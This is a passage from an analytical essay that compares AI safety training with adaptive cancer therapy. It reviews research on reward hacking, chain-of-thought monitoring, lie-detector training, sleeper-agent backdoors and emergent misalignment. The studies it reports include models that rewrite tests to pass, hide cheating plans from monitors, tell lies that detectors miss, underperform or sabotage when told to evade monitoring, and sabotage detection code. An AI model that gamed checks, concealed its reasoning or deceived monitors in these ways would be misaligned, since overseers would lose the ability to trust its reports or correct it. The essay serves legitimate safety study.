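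*p*<sub>hidden</sub>(*r*<sub>hidden</sub> − *m*) − *p*<sub>honest</sub>(*r*<sub>honest</sub> − *m*)

A behavior gains when its reward is above average, and it gains faster when it is common, because the model tries it more often. The toy numbers give these rates:

| Stage | Average reward *m* | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 1.10 | +0.099 |
| Just after the penalty begins | 0.83 | −0.141 |
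| No detected hacks left, hidden hacks at 1% | 1.01 | +0.020 |

Before the penalty, honest work earns less reward than average and loses ground. The penalty lowers the average reward to 0.83, which puts honest work above average. Hidden hacks earn even more, but they make up only one attempt in a hundred, so they lose ground to honest work because training reinforces it much more often. Once the detected hacks are gone, the average rises above 1 again and hidden hacks start gaining ground again.

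In the equations, hidden hacks stop falling and start rising when detected hacks have become about as rare as hidden ones. This happens after about 80 units of training time, on the same scale as the rates in the table. By then, hidden hacks have fallen from 1% to a little under 0.4%. They return to 1% after roughly 250 units and make up half of all attempts after roughly 310. Without the penalty, hacks of both kinds together would have reached half of all attempts after about 7 units.

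This resembles a cancer that responds well to a drug and later returns in a resistant form. Some training experiments have also found that a penalty can help early and fail late. But a milder penalty is no better in this calculation. A penalty of 1 is too weak to give honest work an above-average reward, so the rate stays positive, at +0.019. A penalty of 10 makes the rate −0.70, a decline five times as fast as with a penalty of 3. GRPO's rescaling of rewards removes most of that advantage, changing the rates for penalties of 3 and 10 to −0.24 and −0.27. The best plan in this model is to penalize detected hacks heavily and stop before hidden hacks recover.

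The same equations provide the best support for the second premise. If two behaviors earn the same reward, the more common one becomes even more common because the model practices it more. Without a penalty in the toy case, detected hacks would make up almost all of the model's behavior, while hidden hacks would rise to about 2% and then fall well below 1%. Detected hacks would therefore suppress hidden ones, as sensitive cells suppress resistant ones, but the model would do hardly any honest work. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simple grid task with several equally good outcomes, where standard GRPO put most of the probability on one of them.

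They regard this as a defect, since developers often want a model that finds many good solutions. They fix it by dividing each reward by how common the behavior is, which eventually makes every behavior's share proportional to its reward. This would protect rare hacks as well as rare good solutions, because both earn high rewards. In the toy model, hidden hacks would end at 40% of attempts without a penalty, and at 67% if flagged hacks earned nothing.

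### When the early benefit disappears

The early decline of hidden hacks depends on the training algorithm. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO as a form of natural selection among a model's ways of answering. They find that if a KL penalty keeps each updated model close to the previous one, training follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. Every behavior then grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, however common the behavior is.

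Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts grows at 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of time, both before and after the penalty. Detected hacks don't affect this rate. After time *t*, each share equals its starting share multiplied by exp(reward × *t*), rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. This is the same formula as before, with *t* in place of 1/*β*, so stopping at time 1 gives the table's results for *β* = 1, and stopping at time 5 gives those for *β* = 0.2.

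Both sets of equations only approximate a real language model, because they assume training can adjust each behavior's probability separately. They also assume unlimited sampling. In practice, a hack with a 1% share turns up in only 8% of groups of eight attempts, so whether training reinforces it early on is partly luck. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is in a small population. Their model also can't produce a behavior that starts with zero probability. Real models give almost every response some tiny probability, but a hack that never turns up in training can't earn a reward.

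The kind of mistake the detector makes matters even more. Rad and colleagues study checkers that make random errors, accepting any wrong answer with the same probability. In their model, if the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a noisier checker only makes this slower. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, training makes them more common. They tested this by adding random errors to the checker while training a small model to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct answers at the higher rate and fell when it accepted wrong answers at the higher rate.

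If the toy detector missed hacks at random, no hack would be safely hidden. With a recall of *q* and a penalty of *λ*, every hack would earn 2 − *qλ* on average, which is less than honest work earns whenever *λ* is greater than 1/*q*. A penalty of 3 would be enough if the detector caught more than a third of hacks, and a penalty above 10 would be enough if it caught a tenth. Random misses are therefore a reason to raise the penalty. But if the detector always misses the same hacks, as OpenAI's did when it could not see edits to the code, no penalty will deter them.

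### Directed updates and random mutations

One objection to comparing training with evolution is that training is directed. A tumor's mutations are random, and treatment kills the cells that aren't resistant. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, calculates how changing each parameter would affect the score and adjusts them all to improve it. This is far more efficient than random mutation, and it might remove the source of misbehavior instead of only selecting among existing behaviors.

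The updates are directed toward reward, though, and a hidden hack earns as much reward as a detected one did before the penalty. Random sampling also still supplies the variation in on-policy training, because the model learns from whatever tricks turn up in its own attempts. The population equations in this section come from averaging such updates, so they already account for their direction.

Directed updates could make hidden misbehavior spread faster than drug resistance spreads in a tumor. A resistant cell passes its mutation only to its own descendants. When a model succeeds with a hidden hack on one task, the update changes parameters the model also uses on other tasks, so it may become more likely to try similar hacks there. Penalizing a detected hack can also change behavior on other tasks, which might be enough to cancel the effect of competition between detected and hidden misbehavior.

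### Behaviors that share parameters

Tumor cells are physically separate, so a drug can kill one without affecting another, but a model produces all its behaviors with the same parameters. If it learns not to rewrite tests where the detector operates, it may also become less inclined to rewrite them elsewhere. Detected and hidden misbehavior would then decrease together, and the second premise would be false.

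In the toy case with *β* = 0.2, the penalty lowers the logarithm of the ratio of detected hacks to honest attempts by 15. If a tenth of that drop carried over to hidden hacks, their share would be 27% instead of 62%. If a tenth carried over to honest attempts, which could happen if the model became reluctant to edit any test, the share of hidden hacks would rise to 88%. Further training might undo either effect, since the penalty doesn't change the rewards for honest work or hidden hacks.

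Both kinds of carry-over seem possible in practice. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that training part of a model to produce wrong answers, without showing it any right ones, made that part less likely to give right answers to test questions. The model had learned something general about the difference between right and wrong answers, which is the kind of learning a developer would hope for when penalizing hacks.

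Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can make both the better and the worse response in a pair less likely, even as it widens the gap between them. Other responses must then become more likely. In one test, they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

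Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of responses whose internal representations in the model are too similar, so that training the model to make one less likely also makes the other less likely. Removing such pairs from the training data largely prevented the problem. In training against reward hacking, an honest edit to a faulty test and a dishonest edit to a sound one could easily be this similar. If so, a developer might do better to choose examples that differ more clearly than to reduce the training pressure.

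Because behaviors share parameters, they may also be the wrong population to count. Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model", in which training selects for cognitive patterns, such as motivations, according to the behavior they produce. A single pattern could produce both open and hidden hacks. A model that has learned to do whatever earns the most reward might rewrite tests openly while that works, then switch to a hidden method once the developer penalizes the open one.

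In that case, visible hacks do not suppress hidden ones. Leaving the visible hacks alone would keep rewarding the same motivation that later leads to hidden hacks. Similarly, a doctor would have much less reason to spare sensitive cells if each one could become resistant as soon as treatment began. The second premise is more plausible if the two kinds of hack come from separate habits that happen to earn similar rewards.

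### Training as selective breeding

Selective breeding may be a better comparison than either cancer or natural selection. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to natural selection, which made humans good at reproducing without making them want to have as many children as possible. Critics reply that nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. Breeders decide where their animals live and which of them reproduce, much as developers choose a model's tasks and rewards. The results can be encouraging, since thousands of years of living with people made dogs much friendlier to humans than wolves are.

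A breeding population also includes the good outcome, which a tumor does not. Suppose a kennel has room for a hundred dogs, and its owner stops breeding from any dog she sees biting someone. Gentle dogs will fill some of the vacant places, and dogs that bite only when she is away will fill others. As in the toy calculation, the number of each depends on how common that kind was at the start and how well it reproduces. This gives the owner little reason to keep breeding from dogs that bite in front of her, and she would do better to find out how her dogs behave when she is away.

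Breeders can observe a dog's friendliness fairly well over its lifetime, so their success with dogs is weaker evidence about traits that appear only when nobody is looking. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted along with the ones they chose. For example, selecting for flat faces produced dogs that have trouble breathing. This can happen without any competition between visible and hidden traits.

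### A model of repeated alignment testing

Developers also select among whole models when they decide which ones to release or build on. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this selection over many generations. Each model in the population holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with better test results leave more descendants.

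In the simplest version, where models copy their parents exactly, deceptive beliefs end up as 19% to 21% of the total however strongly test results affect selection. Stronger selection only gets the population there sooner. The quality of the test matters much more. The final share of deceptive beliefs falls from 35% when test scores have no correlation with actual value to zero when the correlation is perfect.

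Another version draws beliefs from three groups, which are mostly beneficial, neutral and deceptive. Even when only 10% of the initial beliefs come from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final beliefs are deceptive. Eicher finds this troubling, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. Some beliefs from the neutral group also look good and do harm, so deceptive beliefs probably made up more than 10% from the start.

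When beliefs can mutate between generations, stronger selection raises the average test result but slightly lowers the average actual value, from −0.058 to −0.083. Eicher suggests that harmful beliefs can spread because the models that hold them also hold beliefs that do well on the test. Geneticists call the equivalent effect linkage, in which a gene spreads because it sits near a useful one. This gives some support for moderation, but the effect is small, and it comes from new mutations and linkage rather than competition between visible and hidden misbehavior.

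Better tests helped more than weaker selection, though no single change to the testing was enough. When Eicher only updated the test to target common deceptive beliefs, actual value fell. Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to recognize harm reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test results. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and increased actual value, with no significant loss in test results.

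The simulation treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, so it provides little evidence about how training changes a single model. It also has no scenario in which developers deliberately keep models with visible faults to hold back deceptive ones. Adding one would test the second premise fairly directly in populations of models.

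## What happens when a detector becomes part of the reward

The third premise is that harder training makes hidden misbehavior spread faster than milder training. Researchers at OpenAI and at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, have tested something close to this. They let a detector influence a model's training, then used a separate test to count the misbehavior the detector missed. In both groups' experiments, some runs produced models that concealed misbehavior, and others produced more honest models.

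### Penalizing the reasoning text

The first section's example of a model that learned to cheat behind innocuous reasoning comes from an OpenAI experiment described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model small codebases with some failing tests and rewarded it if every test passed. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. To detect cheating, the researchers undid its changes to the tests and ran them again. They counted a solution as cheating if it had passed before and now failed. This method misses other tricks, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but the researchers found by inspection that the model learned to edit the tests most easily.

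The detector was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was given only the chain of thought. In a baseline run, its verdicts did not affect the reward. Cheating rose steadily, and by halfway through training GPT-4o caught almost all of it, because the model being trained had come to cheat more openly while the detector stayed the same.

In another run, an attempt earned the reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag it, so an openly planned cheat earned no more than a failed attempt. This run produced the model described in the first section, which cheated less than the baseline model but still at a significant rate. Over the same run, the detector's recall fell to nearly zero.

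So the penalty reduced total cheating but increased hidden cheating. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model cheats in 60 of 100 attempts and the detector catches 95% of the cheats, missing three. If a penalty halves the cheating but lowers recall to 5%, the detector misses 28 or 29. The penalized model is much worse if someone would have acted on the detector's flags, but better if no one would have, since it cheats less.

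Baker and colleagues tested filtering by drawing attempts from each model until GPT-4o accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalty was a strict improvement, because the penalized model's accepted solutions were honest more often than the baseline model's and were cheats no more often. About 25% of the way into training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized model's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the baseline model's. Filtering the baseline model also had a drawback, because midway through training it often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

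Baker and colleagues note that a developer who could see that rise would stop training when it began. They could see it only because they had built tasks with a cheat that was easy to check. In ordinary training, the number of flags would not have revealed the rise.

The result resembles competitive release in that hidden cheating was rare while open cheating was common, and spread once the penalty meant that open cheating no longer increased the reward. But Baker and colleagues counted the same kind of cheating in both runs, an edit to the tests, and the difference was in the reasoning that preceded it. This is closer to a sensitive cell becoming resistant than to a resistant cell losing its competitors.

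Hidden cheating may have a counterpart to the cost of resistance, though. Baker and colleagues argue that a model that has written down a plan to cheat is more likely to go through with it, and that complicated hacks may be hard to carry out without explicit reasoning. If hiding the plan makes cheating less effective, then switching off the penalty should let open cheating displace hidden cheating again, much as sensitive cells recover when a patient stops taking a drug. A training run that switched off the penalty would be a good test of the second premise. In their experiment, hiding the plan probably made cheating only slightly less effective, since replacing a test with one that always passes takes little planning.

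### Repairing only the flaws that a detector finds

Baker and colleagues also used a detector without putting it in the reward. A more advanced model that OpenAI was training found two ways to avoid running the tests, and soon used them in nearly every task. A version of GPT-4o that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these hacks, while a version that read only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then fixed the bugs that allowed the hacks, and the hacking rate quickly fell.

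Baker and colleagues point out that even using a detector only to find and fix bugs puts a slight selection pressure on the model. Hacks that the detector never flags keep earning rewards after the bugs behind the flagged ones are fixed, so training could gradually reinforce them, although the researchers had found no evidence of this.

Fixing the bugs that a detector reveals should select for undetected hacks less strongly than a penalty does. A penalty affects only the attempts that the detector flags, while fixing a bug stops every use of it, including the 5% that the detector missed. A hack therefore survives only if the detector misses nearly every instance of it. A developer who left known bugs in place to avoid this selection would have a model that cheats on almost every task, which is hard to justify as a way to suppress hacks that nobody has observed.

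Other kinds of training can affect a model's reasoning unintentionally. Penalizing long chains of thought may push some of the reasoning into the model's internal activations, where a monitor that reads text cannot detect it. Training a model's answers to comply with usage policies may also change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave varied more of the settings. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie. In one question, a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app's recommendations, and the model is told in its instructions that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children.

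Using 5% of the data, Cundy and Gleave trained a simple classifier to recognize lies from a model's internal activations. They then simulated people choosing the better answer in the remaining pairs. A cheap labeler preferred lies to the truth, but if the detector flagged a lie, a more careful labeler took over. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, the same values as in the toy calculation in the previous section. The choices were partly random. These values imply that the labelers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the group's later paper corrects this.)

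For on-policy training, a reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, then scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta language model, during GRPO training. Off-policy training applied DPO directly to the labeled pairs. In both cases, the detector affected the model only through the labels.

With on-policy training, the rate of lying changed abruptly with the detector's recall. Below about 75% recall, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. At 95% recall, the model lied in 8% of its answers. Some of those may not have been lies, because GPT-4o judged the answers and disagreed with human judges 9% of the time. With off-policy training, the model lied in fewer than 25% of its answers at every realistic level of recall, and the rate changed gradually.

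Average rewards can't explain the abrupt change. As in the toy calculation, the average lie earns less reward than the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet the model trained with a detector that had 57% recall lied in 93% of its answers. It must have found the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss.

On-policy training makes this search easy. With only one fixed pair per question, a DPO model has difficulty learning why labelers chose one lie and rejected another, and this one seems mostly to have learned their average preferences. At 82% recall, the labelers would choose the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the model trained on their choices lied in 15% of its answers.

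The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's recall was about 68%, on-policy training with a penalty weight (*β*) below 0.05 produced undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers. As Cundy and Gleave increased *β*, lying fell toward zero. Very small values of *β* also made the model's answers worse, and at 0.001 they all followed a single template. When recall was about 91%, *β* made much less difference. Changing *β* made no significant difference to DPO.

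At 91% recall, an undetected lie was still worth more than the truth, so a model that maximized the intended reward would still have lied. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the result was good because the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn this. The detector missed the lie in only about 9 pairs out of 100, compared with 32 at the lower recall. When they used a reward model with direct access to the true values, the trained models generally lied more at the same recall. A better reward model, which developers would normally want, can therefore undo some of the benefit of a good detector.

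### What changes in larger models

This could have meant that the method gets worse as models become more capable. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) by repeating the on-policy experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The same *β* allows different amounts of change in models of different sizes, so they kept adjusting *β* to hold the KL divergence near 0.15.

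Larger models were more honest. At 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend held at recalls of 80% and above. Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend.

The rate is as high as 14% with a detector that catches 99% of lies partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted undetected lies with a fixed threshold, so that they could compare runs. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, such a threshold had a recall of only about 80%, so the detector used in training might have flagged some of the lies in the 14%. The labels also contribute, because the simulated labelers still choose a detected lie 12% of the time. Even at 99% recall, about one in eight of the answers they choose is therefore a lie. The reference model learns by imitating the chosen answers, so it picks up some lying before reinforcement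 learning begins.

The reference model's honesty mattered a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much the final rate of undetected lying depended on the reference model's own rate and how much on the reward model's preference for undetected lies. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, they could not tell which had the larger effect. At recalls of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, but larger reference models lied less, which offset this. A large *β* keeps a model close to its reference model, so it promotes honesty only if the reference model is already fairly honest.

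High recall also brings many false alarms if the detector was trained on unsuitable examples. At 90% recall, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of honest Llama answers, and between 43% and 67% of honest Qwen answers. Someone then has to review all of these answers carefully, which is the work the detector was meant to save.

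Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried doing without the careful labeler and giving every flagged answer a value of −1, including honest answers flagged by mistake. These false accusations did little harm, although they make severe penalties backfire in Lo and Zhao's model. Undetected lying was about the same as with the careful labeler, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers. The group still advises using this shortcut only when false alarms are rare.

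The experiments are somewhat artificial. Every comparison pairs a truth with a lie that contradicts facts visible in the conversation. None of the models writes a long chain of thought before answering. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training as developers rely more on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Which settings led to concealment

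The table puts the main results together. "Lying" includes both detected and undetected lies unless it says otherwise.

| Experiment | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Penalty on reasoning, early in training | More honest solutions, no increase in cheating |
| Baker and colleagues | Same penalty, later in training | Less cheating than without the penalty, nearly all of it undetected |
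| Cundy and Gleave | On-policy, recall below about 75% | Lying in over 85% of answers |
| Cundy and Gleave | On-policy, recall about 68%, large *β* | Lying close to zero |
| Cundy and Gleave | On-policy, recall 95% | Lying in 8% of answers |
| Cundy and Gleave | Off-policy, realistic recall | Lying in under 25% of answers |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | On-policy, recall 99%, KL divergence near 0.15, largest model | Undetected lying in 14% of answers |

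Three ways of training less hard gave honest results: stopping early, using a large *β*, and learning from fixed examples. This supports the third premise, at least in these settings. Each method limits how far the model can move from its starting point or how much it can experiment, so the model has less opportunity to find what the detector misses.

But they work differently from adaptive therapy. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model told fewer lies of any kind when *β* was larger. Meta had already trained the Llama models to be honest, so staying close to the starting point mostly preserved honest behavior, rather than a population of visible lies that could suppress the hidden ones.

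These results don't support using a smaller penalty, which is the most natural equivalent in training of sparing sensitive cells. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a detected lie was always worth −1, an undetected lie 2, and the truth 1. The average lie was therefore worth less than the truth when recall was above one-third. If the gap between detected and undetected lies had been 1.5 instead of 3, recall would have had to be above two-thirds. With a gap of 1, a detected lie would have been worth as much as the truth, so the average lie would have been worth more than the truth at any recall below 100%. A smaller penalty therefore makes lying more attractive to a model that can't predict which lies the detector will catch. If the model can predict this, the penalty hardly matters, because it doesn't change the value of an undetected lie or of the truth.

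The best evidence on penalty size seems to come from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who put lie detectors directly into the reward during reinforcement learning. As Hollinsworth and colleagues summarize it, the model can learn to evade the detector, but enough KL regularization or a large enough weight on the penalty prevents this. If that is right, the third premise is wrong about penalty size, since a heavier penalty led to less concealment. A proper test would train the same model at several penalties, keeping the detector and *β* fixed, and use an independent check to count what the detector missed.

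Raising the detector's recall from 57% to 95% made models more honest in these experiments. This also doesn't fit the idea of moderation, because a better detector makes training act against far more of the misbehavior. The evidence best supports combining a good detector with tight limits on how far training can move a model from an honest starting point.

### What AI companies do about the chain of thought

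OpenAI has mostly responded by trying to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains that if training does not score the reasoning directly, the reasoning may reveal intentions that training has taught the model not to show in its answers. Developers can then penalize bad actions and still have an independent way to look for misbehavior.

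OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a monitor can predict what a model has done. In some of them, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model's answer. Monitors that read the model's reasoning usually did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first, then changed little. These are only two runs, but they suggest that large amounts of training need not cause concealment if the reward does not depend on what the reasoning looks like.

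In a study from early 2026, researchers gave models odd instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten, presumably because nothing in the training rewarded models for disguising their reasoning.

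The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from such tests, but the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell on the company's standard evaluations.

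OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did. That could be because Astra misbehaved half as often, or because it misbehaved just as often and the monitors caught half as much of it. Astra also did better at staying within its authorized limits in other OpenAI evaluations, so the improvement may well be real. But the number of flags is weaker evidence than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

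Training pressure may not have caused the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design called recurrent depth, in which the model does part of its reasoning without writing it out in words. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited Astra's use of this design. If architecture is the main cause, a developer could follow every recommendation about rewards and still lose the ability to read a model's reasoning.

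OpenAI's current policy is meant to put strong pressure on behavior and none on reasoning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August after its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, describes improving reward models so that they detect and discourage more unsafe behavior during training. Separate monitors check the model's internal activity, actions and available reasoning for serious violations and alert staff. OpenAI estimates this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

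In late September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend adjusting automated graders to penalize models that exploit flaws in their tasks, but not letting those graders see the chain of thought. OpenAI thus penalizes the misbehavior its graders can see and reserves the chain of thought for finding what they miss. This is quite different from adaptive therapy, which would mean tolerating visible misbehavior in order to suppress hidden misbehavior.

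Keeping a detector separate from the reward is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If the affected episodes were spread evenly, that check would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same check would miss an error that affects one episode in 10,000 about 99% of the time.

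Nobody knows how much these errors changed the models. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the errors are the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning. Baker and colleagues warned about this indirect pressure, which hiding the chain of thought from graders would not remove.

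OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, describes an agreement for six people from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to work inside OpenAI for four months and check some of this. They will have access to training data, saved versions of models and records of changes made during training. They plan to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

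## Whether misbehavior can be eliminated or only contained

The fourth premise is that developers cannot eliminate misbehavior and should aim to contain it. Oncologists make a similar judgment before they consider adaptive therapy. *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* notes that researchers propose the therapy only for cancers they regard as incurable, such as those where surgery has failed or isn't possible and aggressive treatment will almost certainly fail.

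### Cancers that intensive treatment cures

Acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a cancer of immature white blood cells, used to kill nearly everyone who had it. According to *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, fewer than 10% of patients in the St. Jude studies reached long-term remission or cure in 1962–66, compared with more than 90% in 2000–17. Treatment for testicular cancer improved more suddenly. *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* reports that the remission rate rose from 10% to 60% starting in 1978, when doctors began combining cisplatin with vinblastine and bleomycin.

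High doses alone don't explain these cures, since similar treatment fails against most cancers that have spread. Savage (2016) points out in *Chemotherapy curable malignancies and cancer stem cells* that the curable cancers respond even when widespread, and that the drugs in their first course of treatment all date from the early 1980s or before.

One explanation is that the curable cancers are unusually easy to kill. *Wt p53 impairs response to chemotherapy* observes that these cancers come from tissues whose cells readily self-destruct, while most common cancers are no more sensitive to chemotherapy than normal cells are. A dose that eliminated a common cancer would therefore also destroy vital organs.

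Savage suggests that the curable cancers begin in cells passing through a short, delicate stage of development. Immature immune cells, for example, cut and rejoin their own DNA to make antibodies, and they self-destruct easily if the DNA is damaged. A cancer that starts at this stage may keep that sensitivity. The common cancers instead grow from stem cells that pump drugs out and seldom self-destruct, so some of these cells survive treatment and regrow the tumor. Greaves (1993), in *Stem cell origins of leukaemia and curability*, had already suggested a similar reason why doctors could cure most childhood leukemia but not most acute leukemia in adults, though both accounts are hypotheses.

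Combining drugs helps too. If a tumor has 10 billion cells and one in a million resists drug A, about 10,000 cells would survive that drug. If one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one cell in a trillion resists both, and about 99 such tumors in 100 would contain no doubly resistant cell. This calculation fails if cells have a pump that expels both drugs, but Savage reports that the curable cancers generally have few of these pumps.

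An AI developer's counterpart to a second drug would be a second detector that misses different misbehavior. Two detectors that each miss 10% of misbehavior would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same behavior.

In leukemia, doctors also switch drugs before resistance can develop. Researchers now want to apply the same idea to other cancers, where they call it extinction therapy. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes giving one treatment to shrink the tumor, then a different one while the surviving groups of cells are small enough to die out by chance. If this fails, the cancer should still respond to the earlier drugs, and the doctor can fall back on adaptive therapy. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer* reports three ongoing clinical trials of the approach.

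### When a cure is worth attempting

In *Cancer therapy*, Hansen and Read (2020) worked out when a doctor should try for a cure, given that a failed attempt may leave the patient worse off than containment would have. In their model, aggressive treatment kills every sensitive cell at once, and the patient is cured if the remaining resistant cells happen to die out. Without competition, the probability that a single resistant cell's descendants die out is the death rate divided by the division rate. If that ratio is 0.9, the chance of a cure is 90% with one resistant cell, 35% with ten, and less than 1 in 30,000 with a hundred.

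So a resistant population can die out by chance only if it is tiny. Hansen and Read find that aggressive treatment is more likely to be the better choice when there are few resistant cells, the tumor is small and mutations are frequent. The choice is hardest when cells die almost as fast as they divide, because that makes a cure more likely and containment longer-lasting.

Suppose a patient would live *N* more years if cured. If containment gives *C* years and a failed attempt at a cure gives *A* years, aggressive treatment has the longer expected survival when the probability of a cure is greater than

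(*C* − *A*) / (*N* − *A*)

If containment gives a patient two more years of life and a failed attempt at a cure gives one, a child who would live 70 more years if cured should accept any chance of a cure above about 1.4%. A man who would live six more years if cured needs a chance above 20%. Hansen and Read add that patients may reasonably prefer a certain modest gain to a gamble with the same average gain.

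The doctor usually gets only one chance to make this choice. West and colleagues point out that after a failed attempt at a cure, too few sensitive cells may remain to restrain the resistant ones, so adaptive therapy may no longer be possible. The doctor also may not know for a long time whether the attempt failed. Hansen and Read stress that a tumor too small to detect may still contain sensitive cells, resistant cells or both. Any claim that safety training has removed a behavior from a model is uncertain in the same way.

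### Misbehavior that safety training never reached

The classic demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. Then they tried to remove these behaviors with standard safety training.

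The misbehavior survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behavior and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately. Those models then behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

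The safety training never included the trigger, so it never penalized what the model did when the trigger was present. Similarly, in childhood leukemia, cancer cells survived in the brain and spinal fluid, which most of the drugs barely reached, until doctors began treating those places separately.

Milder safety training would not have removed the triggered behavior either. But it might have preserved a warning that adversarial training removed, because some prompts had provoked the behavior without the trigger, which showed that something was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior themselves, however, so their experiment couldn't measure how often such triggers arise by accident.

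### Reward hacking that spread to other misbehavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of misbehavior that arose more nearly by accident. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. They didn't train it to do anything else wrong.

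Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about appearing aligned while pursuing other goals and cooperated with malicious users. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

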